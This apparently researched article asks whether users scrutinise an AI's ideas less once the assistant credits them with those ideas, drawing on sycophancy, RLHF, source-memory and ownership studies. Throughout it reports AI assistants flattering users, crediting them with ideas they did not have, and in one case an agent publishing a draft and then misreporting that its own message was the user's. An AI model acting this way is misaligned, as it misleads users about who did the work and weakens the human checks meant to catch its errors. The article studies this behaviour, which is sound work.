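# Do people check an AI's ideas less when they believe the ideas are their own?

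## What does it mean for an AI to credit a user with its own idea?

An AI assistant gives a user false credit when it states or hints that an idea it produced came from the user. This is a form of what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with users and flatter them. Most researchers who study sycophancy look at whether an assistant endorses things it should correct. False credit raises a different worry, that users may check an idea less carefully if they think it is their own. This matters because people now approve plans, code and documents that an assistant drafted, and their approval is a safeguard only if they can catch the mistakes.

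Suppose an office manager who looks after a small charity's donor database tells an AI assistant that she has been worrying about backups. The assistant proposes a script that copies the database to a second computer every night, overwriting the previous night's copy to save space. She says that sounds sensible and asks for the script. The assistant provides it and says, "Here's your idea for a rolling nightly backup, ready to run." But if something corrupts the database on Tuesday afternoon, that night's run will overwrite the only good copy with corrupted data. The assistant called the plan her idea, although she had only mentioned a worry and the assistant had come up with all the specifics, including this flaw.

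The words "your idea" make her more likely to miss the hole only if a whole causal chain holds:

1. The AI originates an idea.
2. The user comes to believe that they authored it.
3. Believing this, the user checks the idea less.
4. Because of the weaker check, more errors pass.

An AI can falsely credit a user with an idea without the user believing it. A manager may remember that she typed only one anxious sentence, and take the AI's "your idea" as politeness. People can also wrongly believe an idea was theirs without the AI saying so. In *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, a short workshop commentary that relies on older psychology, Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) argue that people overestimate their share in anything that turns out well, and so still see themselves as the main creator after handing much of the work to an AI. Forgetting can have the same result.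 In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found that people who had worked with a chatbot were worse at recalling a week later which ideas were their own.

Believing that an idea is their own could even make people check it more. A manager who thinks the backup plan is hers may expect the blame if it fails, and test it harder for that reason. A weak check also does no harm by itself if the plan is sound, or if a practice restore exposes the flaw before anyone needs the backup. Errors can also get through because the assistant reviews the plan less critically when she calls it "my backup plan". Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and found that adding a statement that the user wrote a piece of work made the model's feedback more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons that were not ties.

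The harm from mistaken authorship is the additional errors people miss when they believe an AI's idea is their own, compared with when they know it came from the AI. A perfect reviewer would be the wrong baseline because many users accept an AI's plan with little checking even when they know its source. Researchers call this overreliance when the output is wrong.

AI assistants do credit users with ideas that aren't theirs, though how often is hard to say. Some of these cases are simple mistakes. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst typos in a draft. The agent found them, then wrote itself a message saying that the typos were intentional and that it should publish the draft, which it did. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*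 (2026), treats such mix-ups as distinct from hallucination, the invention of false facts.

Other cases look more like flattery. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots commonly rephrased and extended something the user had said, then said it had grand implications. One chatbot referred to "the architectural shift you've just articulated". The 19 users are not a representative sample, and Moore and colleagues used 28 labels to classify the messages, none of which recorded who had the idea first.

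Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, came closer to counting how often models wrongly credit users. They gave eleven leading models questions with a user's suggested answer and told each model to end by naming whatever it had relied on. They also asked the same questions without the suggestion. They scored a suggestion as having no influence if the model's answer did not match it, or if the model gave that same answer in at least three of four tries without it. GPT-5 mini still named the user's suggestion in 65% of such cases, and GPT-5.5 in 23%. These users had at least suggested something, so the credit was less far-fetched than in the backup case. The other nine models mostly made the opposite error, acknowledging a suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time when it had changed their answer. This suggests that assistants do not always credit the user.

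### Authorship, ownership and public claims

A person's belief about where an idea came from can differ from how they feel about it and what they tell other people. Believed authorship is a person's belief that they originated an idea, whether or not they did. Felt ownership, which psychologists call "psychological ownership", is the feeling that an idea or a text is "mine". Publicly claimed authorship is what someone puts on a byline or says in a meeting. The office manager might know that the assistant devised the backup plan, feel that it is hers after running it for six months, and tell her director that a colleague suggested it.

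People report a sense of ownership that doesn't match what they know about who did the work. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. 42% said they could definitely have done the task that felt like their own without AI, while 63% said this of the other task. Two respondents who had longed to make children's books and graphic novels but could not illustrate them felt strong ownership of the books they made with AI, though they can hardly have believed they drew the pictures. One respondent who merely approved the AI's work did not feel ownership: "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." The survey is small (64 people described at least one task), and Wei and colleagues recruited through their own networks, which are full of heavy AI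 users, so it can show that this mismatch occurs but not how often.

What people say publicly about authorship is an even weaker guide to what they believe. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, of 30 and 96 people, in which GPT-3 wrote personal texts such as postcards. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the texts, but they tended not to name the AI as author either. In science, editorial bodies bar AI systems from author lists because the systems cannot be held responsible for errors, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026). A paper that lists only human authors may therefore still contain ideas that a model proposed.

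The proposed effect depends on people believing that they came up with the idea. Feeling ownership of an idea might also affect checking, but a study that measures only that feeling cannot show that a mistake about the idea's origin caused the effect. Researchers can ask about origin directly. In the questionnaire from *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people rate how much they contributed to "the core ideas in the writing" and separately rate the AI's contribution, with further items for structure and wording. They can therefore credit both themselves and the AI, or claim the wording but credit the AI with the idea. For a case like the backup plan, researchers would have to ask more specifically who thought of overwriting the old copy.

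### Three meanings of "less scrutiny"

"Checks it less" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person puts in less effort, such as by spending less time, asking fewer questions or skipping a test run. It can also mean that they reject fewer ideas, or that they get worse at telling sound ideas from flawed ones. One of these can change without the others. For example, a reviewer who spends half as much time may judge ideas just as well if they only cut time spent rereading the same paragraph.

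A reviewer can reject fewer plans without getting worse at telling flawed plans from sound ones. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 of each. Psychologists often summarise how well the reviewer tells them apart with a measure called d′ (d-prime). It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of flawed plans rejected, F is the share of sound plans rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing, and higher is better.

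| Reviewer (invented figures) | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Total rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1.68 |
| More lenient | 66 | 10 | 76 | 1.69 |
| Less discerning | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.51 |

The lenient reviewer can tell good plans from bad as well as before but needs more evidence to reject one, so they miss more flaws and reject fewer good plans. The less discerning reviewer rejects as many plans as before but misses 40 flaws instead of 20, a change that a manager who only counted rejections wouldn't notice. If believing an idea is your own makes you lenient, being a little stricter could correct the problem, but if it makes you less discerning, strictness alone will mostly make you reject more good ideas.

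Here, scrutiny means both the effort people spend checking an idea and their success in telling sound ideas from flawed ones. Studies of AI advice often measure only one part of this. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance, and many did not measure all three. In one experiment, a fictional customer persona made up an answer to a question it had no data for, and the researchers recorded whether users adopted the answer. This shows how often users accepted the error, but not whether they tried to check it. A drop in rejections alone is weak evidence about either effort or success.

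### Attribution laundering

The fullest statement of the worry is *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, April 2026), an essay that names Claude as co-author. Tuor coined "attribution laundering" for cases where a model does the substantive thinking and then credits the user with the insight. The model typically writes "building on your insight" or "as you noted" before a conclusion the user had not come close to reaching. Tuor also argues that this creates a feedback loop, in which the more often users receive such credit, the worse they become at judging their own contribution and the less likely they are to notice the next time.

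The essay reports no data. Tuor ran no experiment and did not measure how often assistants use such wording or how it affects people's checking.

Its main example is a pair of replies to a muddled prompt. Response A tells the user, "I think you may be conflating two separate issues. Let me disentangle them." Response B opens with "You're touching on a really important tension here" and offers to draw out what the user is "getting at". According to Tuor, the user was not getting at anything coherent, so Response B misstates who did the thinking. He predicts that people will prefer B "almost every time". But B is also warmer, and only A tells the user that they are confused, so a preference for B would not show that people liked the false credit.

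The prediction matters because of how companies train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to give replies that the second model scores highly. If raters like replies that make them feel clever, training should produce more such replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this. Let g mark whether a reply has some trait, r be the second model's score, called the reward, and β be the strength of the training. For light training, the trait's frequency changes by approximately β·Cov(g, r), with the covariance taken over the replies the assistant would have given before this training. The trait therefore becomes more common if replies that have it tend to earn more reward. The proof holds for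 any trait, so g could mark false credit, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the covariance would then be positive, because that depends on the raters.

The evidence shows a weaker preference among raters than "almost every time". *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, in one widely used dataset, a match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three datasets, people preferred the more validating reply only slightly more often than the less validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing Response B. The researchers rewrote replies to add flattery (one sample includes "just as your insightful question suggests")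 and kept the rest as constant as they could. People showed no preference, choosing the flattering version about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, so the incentive to flatter could be stronger where companies use automated judges in training.

Users may also rate an assistant lower if it sounds like Response A. Naveed and Fain's participants rated a model told to put accuracy before agreement about 0.8 points lower on respect, on a five-point scale, than the same model without those instructions. Versions told to flatter more were rated no higher than the default. None of these studies varied only who got credit for the idea.

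Tuor's central psychological claim is that users keep some critical distance when they think a chatbot is telling them what to do, but have none when they think they reached the conclusion themselves. The second half is false if taken literally, since people drop their own ideas every day. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that people check less, on average, when they believe an idea is theirs, and there is some evidence that people are less critical of arguments they believe are their own. The first half needs support too, because if users already accept a chatbot's advice without much thought, they have little critical distance to lose.

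The essay records one small example of what it describes. Tuor had Claude colour his ideas green and its own blue, and he published his prompts as an appendix. In the sixth prompt, he complains that Claude failed to credit him with the colour-coding, which was his idea, and credited him with spotting a gap in the literature that Claude had found. He did not believe the false credit, but he was looking out for it. Later he told Claude that the draft's claims about RLHF were too strong, and that an earlier training stage, in which models imitate example conversations, might also contribute. He also asked whether the draft's description of his own part as "high-leverage conceptual moves" was itself laundering, and left the phrase in for careful readers to find.

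The finished text is 28% green and 72% blue by character count. Those figures don't count Tuor's small revisions to Claude's sentences, and they make it look clearer than it was who originated the ideas. It is obvious who came up with the plan in the backup case, but one passage in the essay began as a remark by Tuor that he and Claude refined together. He asked for that passage to be left uncoloured because he could not say whose it was. He writes that he is unsure where to draw the line, even with 99 numbered prompts to consult.

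## When do users take an AI's idea for their own?

A user might come to think an AI's idea was their own because they later misremember where it came from, or because the assistant immediately credits them with it. Researchers have studied misremembering much more closely.

### How people work out where an idea came from

People do not store an idea with a label recording who thought of it. According to the source monitoring framework, psychologists' leading account of source memory, they work out the origin afterwards from whatever else they remember. Suppose the office manager finds the nightly backup plan in her notes a week after the chat and wonders whose it was. On this account she goes through something like the following steps:

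1. She recognises the plan as one she has worked on. Psychologists call this item memory, and it can succeed even if she has no idea where the plan came from.
2. She looks for details that come with the memory. If she remembers reading the plan in a chat window, that points to the assistant. If she remembers puzzling over how to save disk space, that points to her.
3. If those details are too faint to settle the matter, she goes by how familiar the plan seems and how easily it comes to mind.

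She can mistake an AI's idea for her own at the last step because chatbots write fluent text that is easy to take in. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier work in which people took this ease as a sign that they had produced the material themselves. The middle step can also mislead her. If she spent an hour turning the plan into written instructions, she will remember thinking hard about backups but may forget that the assistant supplied the plan.

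Psychologists call it unconscious plagiarism when people present someone else's idea as their own because they have forgotten its source. In a classic experiment by Landau and Marsh, which Zindulka and colleagues summarise, participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out material that the experimenter supplied. They later got the source of much of it wrong. People usually remember things they produced better than things they only read, but having produced some of the items can make it harder to remember who produced which when the two people's contributions are very similar. Working with a chatbot is much like this, because the person and the model take turns at the same task in the same window.

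Sometimes people never take in the source. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 people 84 trivia statements, each in a mock screenshot of one of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In a surprise test, people recognised the statements well, but the estimated chance that they remembered a statement as coming from an AI site was zero, compared with 12% for human-written sites. They also hardly ever remembered which website a statement came from, so they may have ignored sources altogether. The study tested only facts that people had read, whereas someone who has developed an idea with a chatbot has more to remember and more that could mislead them.

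### The AI memory gap

Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory, in this case how well people remember whether they or a chatbot produced a piece of work. They gave each of 184 adults in the US and UK eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans, and asked for five ideas per problem, each one to three words long. Participants thought of the ideas themselves for half the problems. For the other half, they took ideas from a chatbot running GPT-4.1-mini and could paste and trim its text but not type their own. They then wrote a sentence elaborating each idea, alone for half the ideas and with the chatbot for the other half, so each participant produced all four combinations of human and AI work.

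About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. Each sentence appeared with the original problem but without the few words of the idea itself. Participants said whether they remembered working on it. If they remembered it, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", then answered the same question about the sentence. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the session would test their memory.

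| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Called the idea their own | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 62.3% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 20.7% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues estimated the percentages correct with a statistical model fitted to the answers. The question allowed only two answers, so the fourth column follows from the third.

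People were usually right about whose idea it was when they had done everything themselves. They did worst when the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, calling the AI's idea their own 62.3% of the time. When they had supplied the idea and the AI had written the sentence, they claimed the idea about as often, 64.0% of the time. So if you knew only that one had supplied the idea and the other had written the sentence, the person's claim to the idea would barely help you work out whose it was.

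Participants seem to have used the wording of a sentence as evidence of whose idea it expressed. They claimed 20.7% of the AI's ideas when the chatbot had also written the sentence, and three times as many when they had written it themselves. The source monitoring account would predict this, since participants could recognise their own phrasing and might remember the effort of writing it. Asked about their strategies, 58.2% mentioned writing style. Some asked themselves whether they could have come up with the idea. One participant remembered the ideas about ocean plastic as mostly their own "because I am very knowledgeable about that topic". That is a reasonable way to guess, but it would lead experts to claim the AI's ideas in their own field.

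Some of these answers were guesses, because participants who didn't know still had to pick one. To separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into stages and estimates a probability for each stage. For ideas, it estimated that people recognised 86% of the solutions they had worked on. When they recognised one, they remembered who had supplied the idea 39% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, choosing the AI 43% of the time and themselves 57%. For a solution that someone recognises, this gives:

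- chance of calling an AI's idea one's own: (1 − 0.39) × 0.57 ≈ 0.35
- chance of calling one's own idea the AI's: (1 − 0.39) × 0.43 ≈ 0.26

People therefore misattribute ideas in both directions, but they are modestly more likely to claim the AI's ideas than to credit the AI with their own. With sentences, they were more likely to credit the AI with one they had written (about 23%) than to claim one of the chatbot's (about 15%), because they remembered who had written a sentence 62% of the time and guessed the AI in 60% of the remaining cases. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that when people forget where an idea came from, it feels like a thought and so like their own, while a fluent sentence reads like something a chatbot would write.

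These averages cannot explain the 37.7%, though. Someone who had no memory of the source and guessed at the average rate would name the AI 43% of the time, and so would be right about 43% of the AI's ideas. Any real memory would raise that figure. People must therefore have leaned further towards "on my own" when the sentence was theirs. Consistent with this, a single model covering both questions failed because people's answers about the idea and the sentence were too strongly correlated.

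In the condition where participants did worst, they rated their confidence in their answers at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Since they did not treat their answers as guesses, it is reasonable to call many of the errors believed authorship. But they were asked directly where the ideas came from, and someone who isn't asked may have no view.

People can also mistake their own ideas for an AI's. In the University of Bayreuth's press release *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka says that people who do this may underestimate their own abilities. If people check ideas less when they believe the ideas are their own, they should check the ideas they wrongly credit to an AI more. Forgetting where ideas came from would then shift some checking from the AI's ideas to the person's, and the total might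 fall only slightly. Whether more errors got through would depend on whose ideas had the worse flaws.

The experiment may overstate how often people claimed ideas they had no part in. Participants wrote the prompts and picked from the chatbot's suggestions. If someone told the chatbot an idea and pasted in the chatbot's wording, the experiment counted "on my own" as a mistake even though it was partly true.

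The week's delay also limits what we can conclude about checking from the result. People often check an AI's plan when it arrives, as the office manager did when she said the backup plan sounded sensible with the assistant's message still on her screen. She is more likely to have forgotten where the plan came from when she reviews the arrangement six months later, or when a colleague asks whether anyone has thought it through. But unlike the participants, she could then scroll back through the chat, or look at a provenance record if she had kept one.

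### Can an assistant create the belief at once?

A user's mistaken belief that an AI's idea is their own has to form within minutes to affect their first check of it. An assistant might cause this by falsely crediting the user with the idea. Researchers could easily test this by giving everyone the same AI idea, having the assistant call it "your idea" to half of them and "my suggestion" to the rest, and then asking who thought of it. No published experiment appears to have done so. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which an interface tells people something false about a choice they have just made.

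In a choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with one they rejected, then ask them to explain their choice. Many people don't notice the swap, and they defend the option they rejected. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Other researchers have since used swaps to present people's own arguments to them as someone else's.

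Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on people comparing AI replies, a task companies use to train assistants. Fifty participants read pairs of replies, picked the better one in each pair and explained why. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." They could not see the two replies side by side on that page. Participants failed to flag 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

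One participant had chosen a reply explaining that people associated the planet Venus, the "morning star", with the Devil. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, under a heading that said the participant had preferred it. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Wu did not measure whether the false heading made people worse at spotting errors in general.

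The 91% figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards although they had never flagged a swap. Some explanations also matched the reply the person had originally chosen, as if they remembered it without noticing the switch. People doing paid work online may notice something odd but not mention it because they trust the site or want to finish the task. Similarly, a user who doesn't object when an AI calls its own idea "your idea" could be ignoring the mistake.

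The heading was also easier to believe than false credit for a whole idea. Participants had just picked a reply, and the page was wrong only about which one. The office manager never proposed a plan, so she would have to believe that she had. Wu's participants were also unfamiliar with the replies, and few probably cared much about them. According to Wu, when researchers swapped people's answers to moral and political questions, on which people often have settled views, participants noticed 33% to 50% of the swaps. An office manager who knows her own systems might be similarly hard to fool about them.

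Users might believe false credit more easily when they contributed something, as they usually do. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, used a language model to trace who introduced each requirement in 638 real conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Users did 75% to 89% of the work of setting goals. The assistants contributed more as the goals became more specific, and in technical work they often added details that users rarely mentioned, such as technical constraints and checks for correctness. The backup plan fits this pattern. If the assistant calls the whole plan "your backup plan", the office manager will remember wanting backups and find the statement true enough.

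Even a requirement that the user typed can begin with the assistant. Kim and colleagues examined a small sample of user-stated requirements that the assistant had influenced. In 60% of them, the user asked for something new in response to a draft or other material from the assistant. A user who sees a draft schedule and says "add a rest stop after lunch" has contributed an idea, but might not have thought of it without the draft.

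People's views of how much they contributed also seem easy to change. When Kim and colleagues showed ten users an analysis of who had contributed what to their conversations, the users' ratings of the contributions moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample was very small, and a detailed analysis is much more persuasive than a passing compliment. But if an analysis can change people's views this much, an assistant's inaccurate account of who did what might also sway them.

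### When AI-assisted work feels like one's own

Most experiments on AI-assisted work have measured how much people feel the work is their own, and they usually find that AI help lowers this sense of ownership. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews research which found that people tend to feel less ownership the less they write, and when the AI supplies the ideas or suggests whole paragraphs. This suggests that assistants don't routinely leave users feeling like the author, though the size of the drop depends a good deal on how the assistant works.

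Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, recruited 502 people in the UK and analysed data from 486. They asked each person for a new use for an existing car feature, such as a camera or a speaker. One group worked alone and another had an ordinary chatbot. In the "model-led" group, people typed an idea of at most ten words and the model rewrote it. Two "human-led" groups developed their own ideas while the model either made suggestions or asked questions. Everyone could edit the final version. Average ownership on a seven-point scale was:

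| How people worked | Felt ownership |
|---|---|
| Alone | 6.11 |
| Model asked questions | 5.71 |
| Model made suggestions | 5.24 |
| Model rewrote the idea | 5.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.99 |

Maier and colleagues had predicted that people in both human-led groups would feel more ownership than those with the rewriting model or the ordinary chatbot. People whose model asked questions did feel more ownership, by a little over half a standard deviation in each comparison. For people whose model made suggestions, the differences were small enough to be chance. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students, and the questions group again felt more ownership in every comparison. The suggestions group now felt more ownership than people with the ordinary chatbot or a version in which the model led over several steps, but still not clearly more than people whose model rewrote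 the idea in one go.

People in the question group may have felt more ownership because they did more of the work. One participant proposed using car cameras for video calls. The model's reply mentioned that the cameras could also see in low light and infrared, and the participant then proposed using them to detect threats. In a sample of conversations, 60% of people in the question group developed their ideas substantially, while 90% of those in the model-led group accepted the model's rewrite with little or no change. The ownership scale included the statement "I have made substantial contributions to the content of the resulting idea", so a high score partly reflects how much people believed they had contributed, and people in the question group often had contributed substantially.

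It would be more troubling if people felt more ownership while contributing less, and there is one good example of this. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with sentences suggested by an AI, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach. They felt 0.85 to 1.0 points less ownership of the AI-assisted texts on a seven-point scale, though some of that gap may be because the documents were of different kinds. For half the participants, the assistant imitated their style from a sample of their writing. This raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points, and they also used about five percentage points more of the AI's text. They had pressed a key or button to accept each suggestion, so they probably knew which sentences were the AI's, and apparently felt more ownership because the text sounded like them.

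Personalisation does not always make people feel that AI text is their own. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, 46 people wrote essays with an AI that drew its suggestions either from passages they had highlighted or from the full articles. Those whose highlights guided the AI felt less ownership, rating it 3.72 out of seven against 4.80 in the other group. They had highlighted more, apparently to give the AI material, and then edited much less, so unrevised AI text made up 92% of their essays, against 71% in the other group. This AI was tailored to the content that interested its users, whereas Zhang and colleagues' assistant was tailored to its users' voice. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites an older finding that people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but not when the text was merely personalised.

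Even the people whose essays were 92% AI text rated their own contribution at 4.64 out of seven, above the midpoint. They may have overestimated it, but the questions also covered core ideas and structure, which someone could reasonably claim while leaving the wording to the AI. Few studies have measured both what people contributed and what they think they contributed, as *Authorship Drift* (2026) points out, so we usually can't tell whether someone's feeling of ownership is too strong.

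People feel more ownership of AI-written text when they write more themselves, up to a point. In experiments from *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people felt more ownership of an AI-written short story when they had to write a longer prompt, largely because they put more of the plot into it. The effect levelled off with even longer prompts. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, instead made short prompts tedious to submit. Their 29 participants could write 150 words, or write fewer and make up the shortfall by holding down a button or pumping a slider. They wrote more and felt more ownership than with a normal button, but everyone used the normal button first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

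In a second experiment, with 30 people, Joshi and Vogel added AI suggestions for expanding the prompt. People wrote even longer prompts but felt no more ownership of the stories, possibly because they discounted details they knew the AI had suggested. If so, they were keeping track of which details came from the AI as they worked, and the confusion that Zindulka and colleagues found may take longer than one session to develop.

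Whether the user or the AI writes first also seems to matter. In interviews for *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI tool for people who write supportive messages to others online, some participants felt that the work was shared when they wrote a reply and the AI revised it. One who had mostly edited the AI's drafts thought it would have worked better for the AI to edit theirs. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 14 participants tied ownership to whose ideas an answer contained, and 12 to who had done the writing. One version of the chatbot asked people for their own view before answering. Participants rated their ownership only slightly higher with this version, but it was their second most common choice when asked which version had given them the greatest sense of ownership. When an assistant asks for the user's view and builds on it, the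 user has made a real contribution that the assistant can credit, but it also becomes easier for the user to overlook how much the assistant added.

People can claim authorship of a text without feeling any ownership of it, as in Draxler and colleagues' "AI ghostwriter" experiments with GPT-3 in 2023. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* reports that participants in those experiments were also more willing to claim texts written with an AI's help than texts written with another person's. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and people may have different habits with assistants they use every day. But the difference suggests one reason why a user might accept false credit without believing it. Claiming another person's work takes credit away from that person, and many people may feel that an AI isn't owed any.

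## Do people rate an idea higher when they are told it is theirs?

Telling people that an AI's idea is theirs can make them check it less only if they judge an idea differently once they think of it as their own. No experiment appears to have tested this with an AI's ideas, but psychologists and economists have long studied how people value their own theories, poems, furniture and designs. In most of that research, people had made the thing or held it, whereas a user falsely credited with an AI's idea has only read it on a screen.

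### A theory made one's own by wording

*The SPOT Effect* (Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides, 2017), named for "spontaneous preference for own theories", is the closest match to false credit. Participants imagined a distant planet with two species, the Niffites and the Luppites, one of which preyed on the other. Some read that they had a theory that the Niffites were the predators, while others read that someone called Alex had this theory. No participant had come up with the theory. According to a passage from the paper in Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016), the instructions simply introduced the theory as the participant's own and kept referring to it that way.

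Participants then saw seven facts, one at a time, and rated how likely the theory was to be true after each one. Jarrett's *Psychologists uncover a new self-serving bias* (2017) describes the first few facts as mild support for the theory (for example, Niffites are bigger) and the last few as strong evidence against it (for example, a report of Luppites eating dead Niffites). On average, participants rated the theory more likely to be true when it was "theirs" than when it was Alex's.

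A second experiment compared the participant's "own" theory with one that belonged to nobody in particular, and participants again rated their own higher. This suggests that people favoured their own theory and were not just suspicious of Alex's. In a third experiment, Gregg and colleagues tested their explanation that people think well of themselves and so assume their theories are good. If that were right, people with a more inflated view of themselves should show more bias. The researchers measured inflated self-views in four ways, including a narcissism scale and a check on whether people claimed to know words that don't exist. People who scored higher on any of these measures did not show more bias, so it remains unclear why the wording had any effect.

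The effect was small, with a d between 0.23 and 0.34 across the experiments. Here, d is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary within a group. It is different from d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells sound plans from flawed ones. If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the "your theory" group would rate the theory higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

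Jarrett concludes that the practical implications are probably limited. But a small shift in opinion can change a fair number of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose half of reviewers would reject a flawed plan if they thought it was Alex's. If being told it was their own raised their opinion of it by 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations, only 37% to 41% would reject it.

An effect on beliefs about imaginary aliens may not carry over to real plans. Participants knew only what they had read about the planet, and nothing depended on their answers. Since the instructions asked them to imagine having a theory, some may have answered as they thought the owner of a theory would. No independent replication appears to have been published. But someone who has spent an hour discussing backups with an assistant has much more reason to feel like an author than these participants did.

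Gregg and colleagues' participants also had no reason to believe they had come up with the theory. If the effect is real, false credit might influence even people who don't believe it. The office manager could take "your idea" as politeness and still think slightly better of the backup plan than if the assistant had called it "my suggestion".

### Prices for poems and paintings

Economists have mostly studied ownership through prices. People who own something usually ask far more for it than other people offer, a pattern known as the endowment effect. Buccafusco and Sprigman (2011), in *The Creativity Effect*, looked for this effect in creative works, where the owner may also be the author.

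In earlier experiments, some people wrote a haiku for a contest with a $50 prize, others were given the chance of winning with someone else's haiku, and a third group could bid to buy a haiku's chance of winning. In one version, writers asked for $20.05 on average and bidders offered $9.21. People who owned a haiku they had not written asked for about as much as the writers did, so the experiment detected no added effect from spending a few minutes writing the poem.

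Buccafusco and Sprigman then tested works that had taken more effort to make. Twenty students at an art school each entered a painting in one of two contests, with ten paintings and a $100 prize in each. The researchers randomly made forty law students either buyers or owners. Each owner was assigned a painting and would get the $100 if it won. Everyone put a price on a painting's chance of winning, not on the painting itself.

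| Role | Average price | Estimated chance of winning | Rating of the painting's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | $75 | 53% | 8.35 |
| Assigned owner | $41 | 42% | 5.56 |
| Buyer | $17 | 32% | 5.18 |

With ten paintings in each contest, the average chance of winning was 10% and the average fair price was $10, so all three groups were too optimistic. The assigned owners most resemble falsely credited users, because they had done nothing to earn the painting. They asked for more than twice what the buyers offered but rated the painting's quality hardly any higher than the buyers did. If the office manager behaved like them, she might be reluctant to give up "her" backup plan even if she didn't think it was much better than other plans.

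The painters did rate their work much more highly, but authorship may not be the reason. They were art students judging paintings they had picked for a contest, while the other two groups were law students. Buccafusco and Sprigman acknowledge that the painters could have asked for more because they had owned their paintings for longer. Neither the hours a painter had spent on a painting nor how attached they felt to it predicted the price they asked.

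People may also ask a high price for something without thinking it is good. In another version of the haiku experiment, a random draw decided the winner, so a poem's quality didn't affect its chances. Authors still asked for $18.92 and owners for $15.98, while buyers offered $5.60, according to a York University summary. One possible reason is that people fear selling a poem that then wins. That fear has little to do with whether someone would spot a flaw in a plan.

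### The value of having built it

People who assemble something themselves tend to value it more. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named this tendency after the furniture company in *The IKEA Effect*. They had some people assemble a plain IKEA storage box and gave others one already assembled. The builders bid an average of 78 cents for their box, and the others bid 48 cents. The builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 out of seven, compared with 2.50 for the others.

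In another experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes, then bid for them with their own money. On average, they bid 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid only 5 cents for it. Others bid 27 cents for origami by skilled folders, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as others valued expert work. The beginners also seem not to have realised that they were overrating it, and people who are unaware of this bias are unlikely to correct for it. When the researchers asked 14 more people to predict what a typical student would bid for their crane, the average guess was 21 cents, slightly more than they bid themselves.

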